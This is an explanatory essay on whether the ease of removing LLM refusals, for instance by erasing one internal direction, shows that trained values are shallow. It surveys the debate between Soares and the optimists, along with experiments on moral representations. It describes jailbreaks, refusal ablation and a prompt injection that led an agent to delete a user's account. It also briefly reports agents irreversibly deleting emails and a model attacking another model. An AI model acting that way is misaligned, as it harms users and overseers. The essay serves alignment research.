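# Does the shallowness of safety training undercut the case that AI values generalize?

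## How a language model gets its knowledge and its refusals

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies train these networks further to turn them into assistants. Part of this process, called safety training, aims to make the assistant refuse harmful requests and behave well. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider. The models' lists covered 84 to 89% of the points on lists written by philosophers. But in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) switched off the refusals of 13 openly available chat models by erasing one pattern from each model's internal computation, with little effect on its other skills. Refusal therefore looks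 much shallower than moral knowledge, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether this is a reason to distrust everything else that training has taught a model about values.

### Pretraining

Language models work in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The network takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) has the standard notation:

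$$o_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_t$ is the token at step $t$ of the answer, $o_{<t}$ is everything the model has already written, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The model's earlier words are part of its input, so opening with "Sure, here is" rather than "I'm sorry" changes the probabilities for the rest of the answer.

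Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the network over a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Predicting text well requires some knowledge of arithmetic and ethics, though nobody teaches the network either one directly. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a network cannot continue reliably without some method for long multiplication. They also had a pretrained model continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the continuation, David protects his own ambitions and writes her a lukewarm reference. A network that can write this has some working model of ambition, loyalty and betrayal.

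This is the likeliest source of the moral knowledge that Zhu and Lazar measured. Four small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, did almost as well as the large ones at the listing task, covering 81 to 86% of the philosophers' points. Their free-form answers to the same dilemmas scored only 54 to 58%, against 68 to 72% for the three large models. Small models therefore seem to know which considerations matter but have more trouble putting them together in an answer. The coverage figures should be discounted somewhat, because an automated judge did the matching and the models' lists included many considerations that the philosophers had left out, which gave them more chances to match. Zhu and Lazar also cite a less favourable study by Shaw and colleagues, in which emotional context with no moral relevance shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in clear-cut cases. Still, the arguments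 in this debate require only that models have the moral concepts, not that they are flawless ethicists.

### Post-training

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues documents. It has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing them, though it can pass for an assistant if its input looks like a transcript of one. An early method, which Marks and colleagues describe, put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model act as an assistant by default.

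The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Pretraining the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages on selected text, took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 graphics processors. Post-training took about nine more days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

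Post-training for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, began with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. The developer trains the model to predict those answers just as it earlier predicted web pages. The 32-billion-weight model learned from about 2.25 million demonstrations, mostly of mathematics, code and exact instruction-following. About 86,000 of them, or 4%, were safety prompts with answers written by another company's model, DeepSeek R1.

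The next stage was preference training. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) briefly describes the procedure. An AI model can do the ranking instead of people, and newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 such pairs, about 6% of them on safety prompts. Nobody ranked the answers; the better one in each pair came from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model of the same family. The aim was to improve reasoning, so the term "preference" fits only loosely here.

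The last step was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result (or a language model judges it where no program can), and the algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. The roughly 100,000 prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Safety was not one of the four areas. On the developers' safety tests, the 7-billion-weight version scored 65.8 after the demonstrations, 67.7 after the preference pairs and 70.7 at the end, so most of the final score came from the demonstrations or the pretraining before them.

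These proportions come from one open research model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, says that the document plays a crucial role in the training of these models, so values may well take up a larger share of it.

Each step of post-training adjusts the weights produced by the previous step. Fine-tuning does the same to a finished model, using a comparatively small dataset, sometimes only thousands of examples, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Some methods deliberately limit how much the model changes. In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is a constant $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy.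 A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference copy.

### Activations and directions

It takes a little geometry to describe what such a change does inside the network. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, a large model from 2020). The numbers that it computes along the way are its activations. Every layer reads the current list, works something out, and adds the result back:

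$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the list for one token as it enters layer $l$. $a^{(l)}$ comes from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ comes from a small network that works on one token position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They think of it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes into it stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them deletes it. The list may hold hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the network converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

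A direction is a fixed pattern in an activation's list of numbers, scaled to length 1. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The result is the strength of the pattern in the activation. For example, in a toy network with only two numbers per token, projecting an activation of (7, 1) onto a direction of (0.6, 0.8) gives 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5.

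One can also change the strength. Subtracting five times the direction, or (3, 4), from (7, 1) leaves (4, −3), whose projection is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. This removes the pattern but keeps whatever lay at right angles to it. Arditi and colleagues write the subtraction as $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is the direction, and perform it at every layer and every token. Adding a multiple of the direction makes the pattern stronger instead.

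Researchers often find a direction for a quality by averaging the activations over texts that have it and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. They have found directions for truth, sentiment, humour and many other qualities. Many researchers think models generally store concepts as directions, but this is still a hypothesis.

Studies using these tools suggest that post-training doesn't rearrange much of what pretraining built. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) summarises results from Reblitz-Richardson, who trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. The probes could tell moral from neutral content at the earliest layer of a model called OLMo-2, and their accuracy levelled off early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that a direction for a character trait, extracted from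 an early pretraining checkpoint, still pushes the finished assistant toward that trait. Marks and colleagues point to a similar continuity in sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many separate features, since an autoencoder trained on a base model usually works on the post-trained model too. The probes are the weakest evidence of the three, because a classifier can find information that the network never uses, and moral text may differ from neutral text in its vocabulary alone. The trait directions are stronger evidence because adding them changes what the model does.

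### What a refusal is

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. Arditi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because checking for phrases can miss what the response actually does, they also use a second model to judge whether it is harmful. Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) distinguishes 11 categories of refusal, some of which cover requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Inside the network, refusals based on safety and content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of these vague or impossible requests.

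The refusal rate is a poor measure of a model's values. Even for harmful requests, refusing is only one of the acceptable responses. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, names categories of request that call for "refusal or safe completion". Askell and colleagues count refusing a reasonable request as a fault, along with moralising and needless warnings. They want Claude to avoid even white lies, to care about users' long-term wellbeing and not to undermine human oversight, and hardly any of that involves refusing. A model that never refuses could still be honest in every answer, and reliable refusals don't prevent a model from flattering and misleading users in all its other answers.

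Recognising harm and refusing to help with it are also separate processes inside the network. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found a different direction in the model's activations for each. A jailbreak, a prompt built to get past a model's safeguards, can suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful.

Still, losing the habit of refusing is worse than losing, say, a polite tone, because refusals are where avoiding harm conflicts with being helpful.

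### Soares's prediction

The worry about shallow alignment is older than these experiments. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, predicted a "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system will at some point generalize far beyond its training, well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that at the same time "its alignment properties are revealed to be shallow, and to fail to generalize". He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection optimized apes for passing on their genes, but it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Humans later became clever enough to pursue reproduction on purpose, but they kept the same desires and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

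Soares expects a repeat because many different kinds of training push toward accurate, useful thinking, while nothing of similar strength pulls a system's goals toward the ones its developers prefer. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the optimists' reply that alignment should generalize at least as far as capabilities do. Soares said in advance that he would consider a model answering moral questions as well as it answers any others "not much evidence either way". On that view, Zhu and Lazar's percentages have little bearing on the dispute. His prediction concerns what happens to a system's alignment when its own abilities increase sharply. A person with access to the weights removing the refusals is a different event, even though the ease of doing so can look like an early sign of the shallowness he predicted.

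## The argument that values generalize because they share representations with capabilities

Optimists reply to Soares that a language model learns about harm and fairness the same way it learns about chemistry, by predicting text. If its trained behaviour depends on what it knows about harm and fairness, the behaviour should carry over to new situations along with the rest of its knowledge. This shared-representation argument has four premises:

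1. Pretraining builds value concepts, meaning internal representations of things such as harm, honesty and fairness, because human text is full of them.
2. Post-training ties the model's behaviour to those concepts and does not build new ones.
3. Behaviour that a concept governs extends as far as the concept does.
4. The model also uses the concepts for prediction and planning, so they improve as its capabilities improve.

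The conclusion that trained values generalize as far as capabilities do requires all four premises, but most people who are optimistic on these grounds defend only two or three.

### A harm detector trained on poisons

Suppose a toy network computes only two numbers for each request. The first measures how badly the request would hurt someone, and the second measures how much it has to do with chemicals. Requests for help with poisoning someone get (9, 9), and questions about unblocking a drain get (1, 9). Subtracting the harmless pair from the harmful one gives the direction (8, 0). A detector that uses this direction multiplies the harm number by 8 and the chemistry number by 0, so poisonings score 72 and drains score 8. The natural threshold is halfway between them, at 40.

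Now someone asks how to cut the brake cable on a neighbour's bicycle, which comes out at (9, 0). The score is 72, so the detector flags the request, as premise 3 predicts, although all its training examples were about chemicals. Premise 4 would apply to a harm that the network doesn't yet represent well, such as telling a hiker that a flooded crossing is safe. At first this might come out at (2, 0) and pass. If more pretraining improves the network's representation of rivers and drowning, the harm number might rise to 8, and the old detector would then catch the request without retraining.

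The detector depends heavily on which harmless examples it learns from. With birthday poems at (1, 0) in place of the drains, the subtraction gives (8, 9) and the halfway threshold is 80.5. The drain question scores 89, which is a false alarm, and the brake cable scores 72 and goes undetected. Both detectors sort their own training examples perfectly, but the second has mostly learned to detect chemistry.

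Real detectors fall somewhere between these two. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with prompts that use alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests. One pair asks how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process (a running program). Each probe was tested on kinds of prompt absent from its training. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The probes beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20. On a second collection of prompts, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes evidently detected harm to some extent, but they also responded a good deal to harmful-sounding language.

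### Who defends which premise

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that alignment should generalize further than capabilities. He started from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that the reward model usually generalizes better than the language model it trains. He took this to suggest that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small network, or even a single linear layer, to a large language model, and this works well. What people reward must therefore be a fairly simple function of what the large model already computes. He expects this because people write about their values constantly, and a model that learns from their writing gets the values mostly "for free".

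He adds more general reasons. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and people can usually tell whether a situation is good long before they know how to bring it about. Small children know what they want but are bad at getting it. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also treat it as bad and lose little, whereas a planner that is unsure how the world works has no safe default.

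These reasons support premise 1 and, less directly, premise 4. The comparison with proofs makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, since a proof checker has fixed and correct rules, while a judge of outcomes may be confidently wrong. Caution under uncertainty also helps only if the model is uncertain about the cases it would otherwise get wrong. In 2024 Millidge could cite the struggles of AI agents as evidence that acting is harder than understanding, but agents have improved greatly since then. He also admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts from trained habit without explicit planning. That leaves open premise 2, which most of the dispute is about.

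The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). It would be hard to point to the trees in a simulation of every molecule in a forest, even though the simulation contains all there is to know about them. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often end up with a single neuron or direction for "tree". Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that still matters far away from the object after noise has wiped out the rest. A system with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict anything at a distance. He gives about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will also have a simple representation of human values.

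Wentworth is much less hopeful about the next step, in which training makes a system act on that representation. Any data about what people want is a proxy for what they really want, and the process that collects it has its own quirks. The data has to be good enough that a system can fit it well by using its model of human values, but noisy enough that the system can't do better by modelling the collection process. Wentworth says it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He also worries that developers who keep whichever systems seem well behaved will select for systems that look good to them. He therefore gives this step only a 10–20% chance of working, assuming the simple representation exists. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10% in the short term. He guesses half that in the long term. If this step did work, he thinks the result would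 be close to the best case, because the AI would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values.

Quintin Pope is also optimistic about generalization, but mostly for other reasons. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) compares eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expects none of the techniques to clash disastrously with any of the advances. For example, if human feedback works on models trained with one recipe, developers can expect it to work on models trained with a better one, after some ordinary engineering. This claim is about methods that developers reapply to each new system, so it could be true even if the values already inside a model never generalized. Pope worries more about AI systems that keep refining their own training data, because such feedback loops could move them away from human-compatible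 values.

Pope comes closer to the shared-representation argument in "AI is easy to control", an essay with Nora Belrose. They think human values are easy for a network to learn and easy to connect to its decisions, so they conclude that an AI would become aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilization. Steven Byrnes reports in a critical response, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

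The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) gives the most complete version of this argument. It argues that nobody can learn language properly without learning the norms of its use, such as that a promise binds the speaker and that an excuse accepts a standard but claims an exception to it. A model that predicts text well therefore absorbs a great deal of human evaluation, and post-training selects from what the model has absorbed. The essay cites a March 2026 study of strategic games in which base models predicted people's choices better than post-trained models by nearly 10 to 1 in games with several rounds. Post-trained models did better in single-round games, where people stay closer to the textbook answer. These results fit the idea that post-training narrows a wide range of human behaviour, but they are little evidence of whether the narrower range will hold up in new situations.

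The essay expects alignment to deepen as models grow and learn richer representations of human norms (premise 4). It says either of two findings would refute its argument: that base models do not become more or less human-like depending on how the prompt is framed, or that post-training can align an agent that has never learned from human data as easily as it aligns a language model. Neither finding would test premise 3. Cosmos Institute also accepts that models inherit bad traits along with good ones. The essay attributes an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos tried to attack another model that had rejected its work to human-like corner-cutting under pressure. That may be right, but then, by premise 1, a model learns the concepts for cheating and intimidation as readily as those for honesty, and its values depend on which of them post-training selects.

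### Value concepts in pretrained models

Premise 1 has the longest experimental record. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), Freire, Tan and Emmons used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. In one pair, somebody buys a new toothbrush and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums. The researchers collected the lists of numbers that various models compute for such texts and found the single direction along which the lists varied most. This step used no labels, and they needed the human rankings only to learn which end of the direction was pleasant.

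With the best of many combinations of model and prompt, this one direction ranked 73.7% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. An older model, BERT-large, reached 74.6% after training on the whole labelled dataset. The result was striking at the time, but it depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Larger models also did not always do better, which is some evidence against premise 4.

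Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) later looked beyond pleasantness. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, they extracted directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns that one psychological theory treats as the basis of morality. They found the directions using short invented scenarios, then tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions separated moral posts from the baseline in all seven base models. Some of the separations may be slight, since the lowest reported AUC is 0.55 and guessing gives 0.5. The directions also affect what the models write. When Yu and colleagues added or subtracted them, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the size of the change in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern.

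In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from 23 models. They averaged the activations for very typical examples of each moral category and checked whether opposite categories pointed in opposite directions. Sanctity and degradation did in every model, but care and harm pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 models, as did authority and subversion in 21. People regard some actions as more typical cases of harm than others (a killing more than a slap, for example). The models reproduced this ordering only loosely, with rank correlations that averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55.

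The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Texts about care and texts about harm both involve people who suffer, so their average representations can point the same way even if another direction distinguishes them. Pretrained models seem to have value concepts good enough to sort moral text, but the finer structure of these concepts only roughly matches the human one. This matters for premise 3 because behaviour tied to a rough concept will inherit its mistakes.

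### From concepts to behaviour

Several of the same experiments bear on premise 2. Tsatsos applied the harm probes trained on base models, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of each model and to a version trained on 800,000 examples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose. Yu and colleagues found larger changes. Post-training strengthened the care direction in one Llama model and weakened all five moral directions in one Qwen model. Still, the later models in both studies kept the concepts, so the second half of premise 2, that post-training doesn't build new ones, looks roughly right.

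Whether it ties behaviour to the concepts is harder to establish. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied a simple case in which the tie exists by design. Their agents chose among descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and received people's moral ratings as rewards. Each agent had a fixed table of similarities between actions, taken from a language model, and could learn only how to get from similarities to ratings. In the mathematical version, its predictions for new actions are

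$$\hat{y}_g = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y_p$$

Here $y_p$ is the list of ratings for familiar actions, $K$ holds the similarities among those actions, and $K_*$ holds their similarities to the new ones. An agent that has learned that stealing candy is bad will also give shoplifting a low rating if its table treats the two as similar. Wynn and colleagues let the agents learn from 25 actions and then tested them on 25 others with no further learning. Agents whose similarities were closer to human judgements earned higher moral ratings and took fewer immoral actions. Errors in $K_*$ did more damage than errors in $K$, which makes sense because $K_*$ connects the familiar actions to the new ones.

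This is good support for premise 3 when the agent has no other way to earn reward. Language models have many other ways to fit their training data, and Li and colleagues show how much that can matter. They used two methods to train four models on 251,334 moral judgements from the public. The first was ordinary preference training, in which the models learned to favour the right verdict over a wrong one. Their accuracy on new judgements rose to between 69% and 78%, but their internal similarities came no closer to the human ones. They also became easier to attack. For an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the share of successful attacks on the HarmBench test rose by 11 percentage points.

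The second method adjusted the activations directly, without rewarding any answers, so that actions people judge alike would have similar representations. The Qwen model's verdicts improved only a little, but successful attacks fell from 26% to 15%, and they fell in the other three models too. Part of the improvement reflects a general increase in refusals, since the three Qwen models also began to refuse more harmless requests. A control run with scrambled judgements achieved about a fifth of the reduction. Even so, the contrast with preference training counts against the assumption that ordinary post-training ties behaviour to a concept. The preference-trained models had learned to give moral verdicts, but this did not help them resist disguised harmful requests. Their training seems to have attached the verdicts to something narrower than the concept of harm, as happened with the toy detector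 that learned chemistry.

Something similar may happen when chat models start to act as agents. *May research note* (2026), on how trained values carry over to new settings, observes that developers often train models to hold back in conversation when unsure whether a response is safe. The same models often fail to hold back when they work as agents, and do things like irreversibly delete emails.

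### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

The most important objection is that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. Soares makes this objection in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), which he wrote after skimming Pope and Belrose's essay. He says nobody doubted that an AI would figure out what humans want, and that getting it to care is "the hard bit". In his comparison with evolution, humans know how reproduction works but want something else.

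His other example is an AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might copy his habits of thought very well and then use them to notice that it isn't human. A careful thinker would then ask what its motivations were before helping the strange beings who built it. The better the AI had learned von Neumann's way of thinking, the more likely it would be to ask this.

There is a general reason to expect knowledge and motivation to diverge. A false belief leads to bad predictions, so training and experience correct it, but a slightly wrong preference need not cause any bad predictions. The pressure that improves a model's concept of harm therefore does not automatically make the model dislike harm more. A competent poisoner, for example, needs to understand harm at least as well as a doctor does. Premise 4 is thus a claim about understanding, and it helps the optimists only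 if they have already established the link in premise 2.

Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. He said that he and Belrose had not simply assumed that knowing implies caring, but were arguing about the order in which a network learns things and how easily values connect to decisions. That kind of claim could answer the objection. But as one commenter pointed out, the essay's examples are of models evaluating situations morally or picking up a moral rule, which are also examples of knowing. Wentworth's 10–20% is an estimate for the missing step from knowing to caring, and he is not hostile to the idea.

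Pope gives a better answer to the comparison with evolution in his essay on the sharp left turn, where he points out that each person learns their values afresh from rewards and experiences in their own lifetime. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two training runs than like one trained system in two environments. The human genome also had to work mostly through simple signals such as sweetness, because it has little room to specify a concept like "having descendants", whereas post-training starts with a network that already has the concepts. This weakens the analogy considerably, though it shows only that post-training could attach behaviour to the right concept.

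Matthew Barnett offers a more modest reply in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He grants that Soares and his colleagues never expected AI to be ignorant of human values, but notes that they once described writing a function to measure how good any outcome is as a hard problem. By his account, GPT-4 can already tell good outcomes from bad ones fairly well when asked, and is probably on its way to doing so about as well as a person. He thinks Soares and his colleagues should therefore be somewhat more optimistic. If he is right, developers have, or will soon have, a model that can judge outcomes well enough to guide a system's decisions. They would still have to connect the model to those decisions and ensure that it guides them reliably even when the system looks for outcomes that fool it.

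Another reply is that present models do act on what they know. They help with tasks when asked, and we would normally take a stranger's help as some evidence that the stranger cares. This counts in the optimists' favour, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a stranger, because training rewarded the models for helping in such situations, and the disagreement is about very different ones.

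Cosmos Institute considers the objection that an actor who can play a saint or a villain equally well is not therefore a saint. It answers that a model which has learned the full range of human moral life has the structure that makes post-training work. That is a reasonable defence of premise 1, but the actor still needs a reason to keep playing the saint. Experiments that train a trait in one domain and look for it in others test generalization more directly than analogies do.

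### What a small reward model implies

Millidge's observation about reward models can support either side, because shared representations help whichever values are attached to them generalize. If a single linear layer on top of a language model is enough to predict what people approve of, then the language model must already represent most of what matters, which helps anyone who wants to teach it values. But the layer is very easy to change. Reversing the direction in the toy example, from (8, 0) to (−8, 0), makes the harm detector give its highest scores to harmless requests and its lowest to harmful ones. A system that minimized this new score would seek out harm, and its preference would generalize from poisons to brake cables as smoothly as the original did.

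The reward model is also usually a separate network from the assistant. Even if the reward model generalizes well, the assistant has to learn from it, and the remark that prompted Millidge's argument was that the assistant generalizes worse. Millidge warns that a language model optimized hard against a weaker reward model can find and exploit its mistakes. The small add-on shows that a developer can specify a good deal about values with little further work after pretraining, which gives some reason to expect that another developer could replace those values just as easily.

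## What it means for alignment to be shallow

If a second developer can replace a model's values as cheaply as the first one specified them, it is natural to call those values shallow. But the word covers at least five different properties:

- Positional: training changes mainly the first few words of an answer.
- Dimensional: a few directions or components in the network carry the behaviour.
- Detachable: someone can remove the behaviour at small cost while the model's capabilities stay intact.
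- Cue-bound: the behaviour responds to surface features of a request, such as alarming words, and not to what makes the request harmful.
- Motivational: the model behaves well for some reason other than the value itself, like a shopkeeper who is honest only because customers count their change.

Soares's prediction is mostly about motivation, while the best-known experiments on refusal measure position, dimension and ease of removal. Whether those experiments support him depends on how closely those three properties are connected to motivation.

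### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Much of the talk of shallowness goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The result supports their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, according to which a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

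"Alignment" here means turning a text predictor into a useful assistant. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, with answers that declined some or all of the request. After this training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. These samples are tiny, but 13 examples can't have taught the model what is wrong with 30 different requests, so it was probably drawing on concepts from pretraining, as the optimists would expect. Its weaker performance on implicit intent suggests that its caution also depended partly on explicit cues in the prompt.

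Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) separates the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining from the claim that post-training is mostly style, and disputes the second. It notes that *LIMA* mainly tested chat, where a change of style can improve results a lot. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) tries to measure the superficial part of alignment by how much a base model improves when only its output layer changes. That part was large for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it did not account for all of alignment, and mathematical reasoning needed more than the output-layer change.

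Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace "superficial" with a quantity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The measure is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$, given access to the model's weights $\theta$. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs and reported their lengths as upper bounds. On school mathematics problems, their three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

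The last few points can require far larger programs. The smallest model kept improving on the same problems until the programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this result to answer critics like Raghavendra, who had observed that performance keeps rising with more training. They argue that whether an adaptation counts as superficial depends on the score one demands. They also see no reason to restrict superficial changes to the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did.

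A 545-byte program is too short to contain school mathematics. It selects an ability that the weights already contain, so its length measures how much information it takes to select the ability, not how much the ability involves. This also supports premise 2, because it means post-training can work with what pretraining built, so optimists and pessimists are to some extent citing the same finding.

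Li and Kim (2024) apply the idea to safety. Their Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis is that safety training teaches a model to classify requests as ones to comply with or refuse, and gives it some stock ways of refusing.

### How the five senses come apart

A user can easily change the language a model answers in by typing "Answer in French", but the output language need not be dimensionally shallow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons spread through the network, and no single neuron that controls the output language.

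Positional shallowness is compatible with a well-informed decision about whether to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) explains why training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write demonstrations hardly ever start helping with a harmful request and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never starts to comply, so it is never penalized for what would have followed. None of this determines how the model chooses its opening, which may draw on much of what it has learned, just as a doctor's first sentence telling a patient to go to hospital may rest on twenty years of experience.

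Behaviour that depends on particular cues can score well on standard tests. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe a model trained to reject prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers plant in material an AI agent reads. The model rejected over 90% of the attacks on a standard benchmark. But when a retrieved text included a request to demonstrate the account-deletion feature on a particular user, as part of quality testing, the trained model deleted the account, while the original model refused. The request contained none of the words that training had linked to danger, and such attacks succeeded 78% of the time against the trained model. In other tests, a single word associated with attacks raised the rate of mistaken refusals by up to 50%. The safety training had made the model less safe on these attacks, and counting directions or first tokens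 would not have revealed this.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner test of whether models follow cues or values. A model reads about a user who always prefers, for example, a formal assistant that avoids harm over a casual one that is fair. It must then predict whether the user would choose a casual assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, and more examples made no difference. Telling them to go by the value raised the figure to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

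These results are worse than they might look, because random guessing would score 50%. But the style and the value predicted the user's earlier choices equally well, so a model that went by style was not making a logical mistake. The models were also inferring a stranger's preferences from examples in a prompt rather than from training, and the test does not measure the models' own values. The test does show that a model can understand a value and still pick up on something else when both fit the data, which is the main threat to premise 2.

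Motivational shallowness is the hardest kind to observe. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* tries to infer it from the fact that jailbroken models comply with even straightforward harmful requests, such as one for a methamphetamine recipe. The model can predict from its training data that people disapprove of such help, and no rater ever marked that recipe as a good answer. The essay therefore concludes that safety training taught something that produces refusals in familiar cases but isn't the intended rule.

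The argument does distinguish knowing from acting. But it doesn't establish what motivates the model when it isn't jailbroken, because a jailbreak could also work by interfering with a sincere disposition. A few drinks can make a considerate man rude, which doesn't show that he never cared about his friends. Conversely, a con man may behave honestly for years, in every sentence and every situation, with habits that would be very hard to break. His honesty is deep in the sense that it is consistent and hard to change, but he doesn't care about being honest.

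### A refusal threshold

A small addition to the toy harm detector shows why ease of removal is poor evidence about the rest. The detector that learned from poisonings and drains gave poisonings a score of 72, the drain question 8 and the request to cut a brake cable 72. Suppose the network refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold:

$$\text{refuse if } h(x) > \tau, \qquad \tau = 40$$

In a realistic version, the harm score $h$ would draw on much of what the network has learned about poisons, bicycles and how people treat one another. Computing it might take billions of weights, whereas the threshold $\tau$ is a single number.

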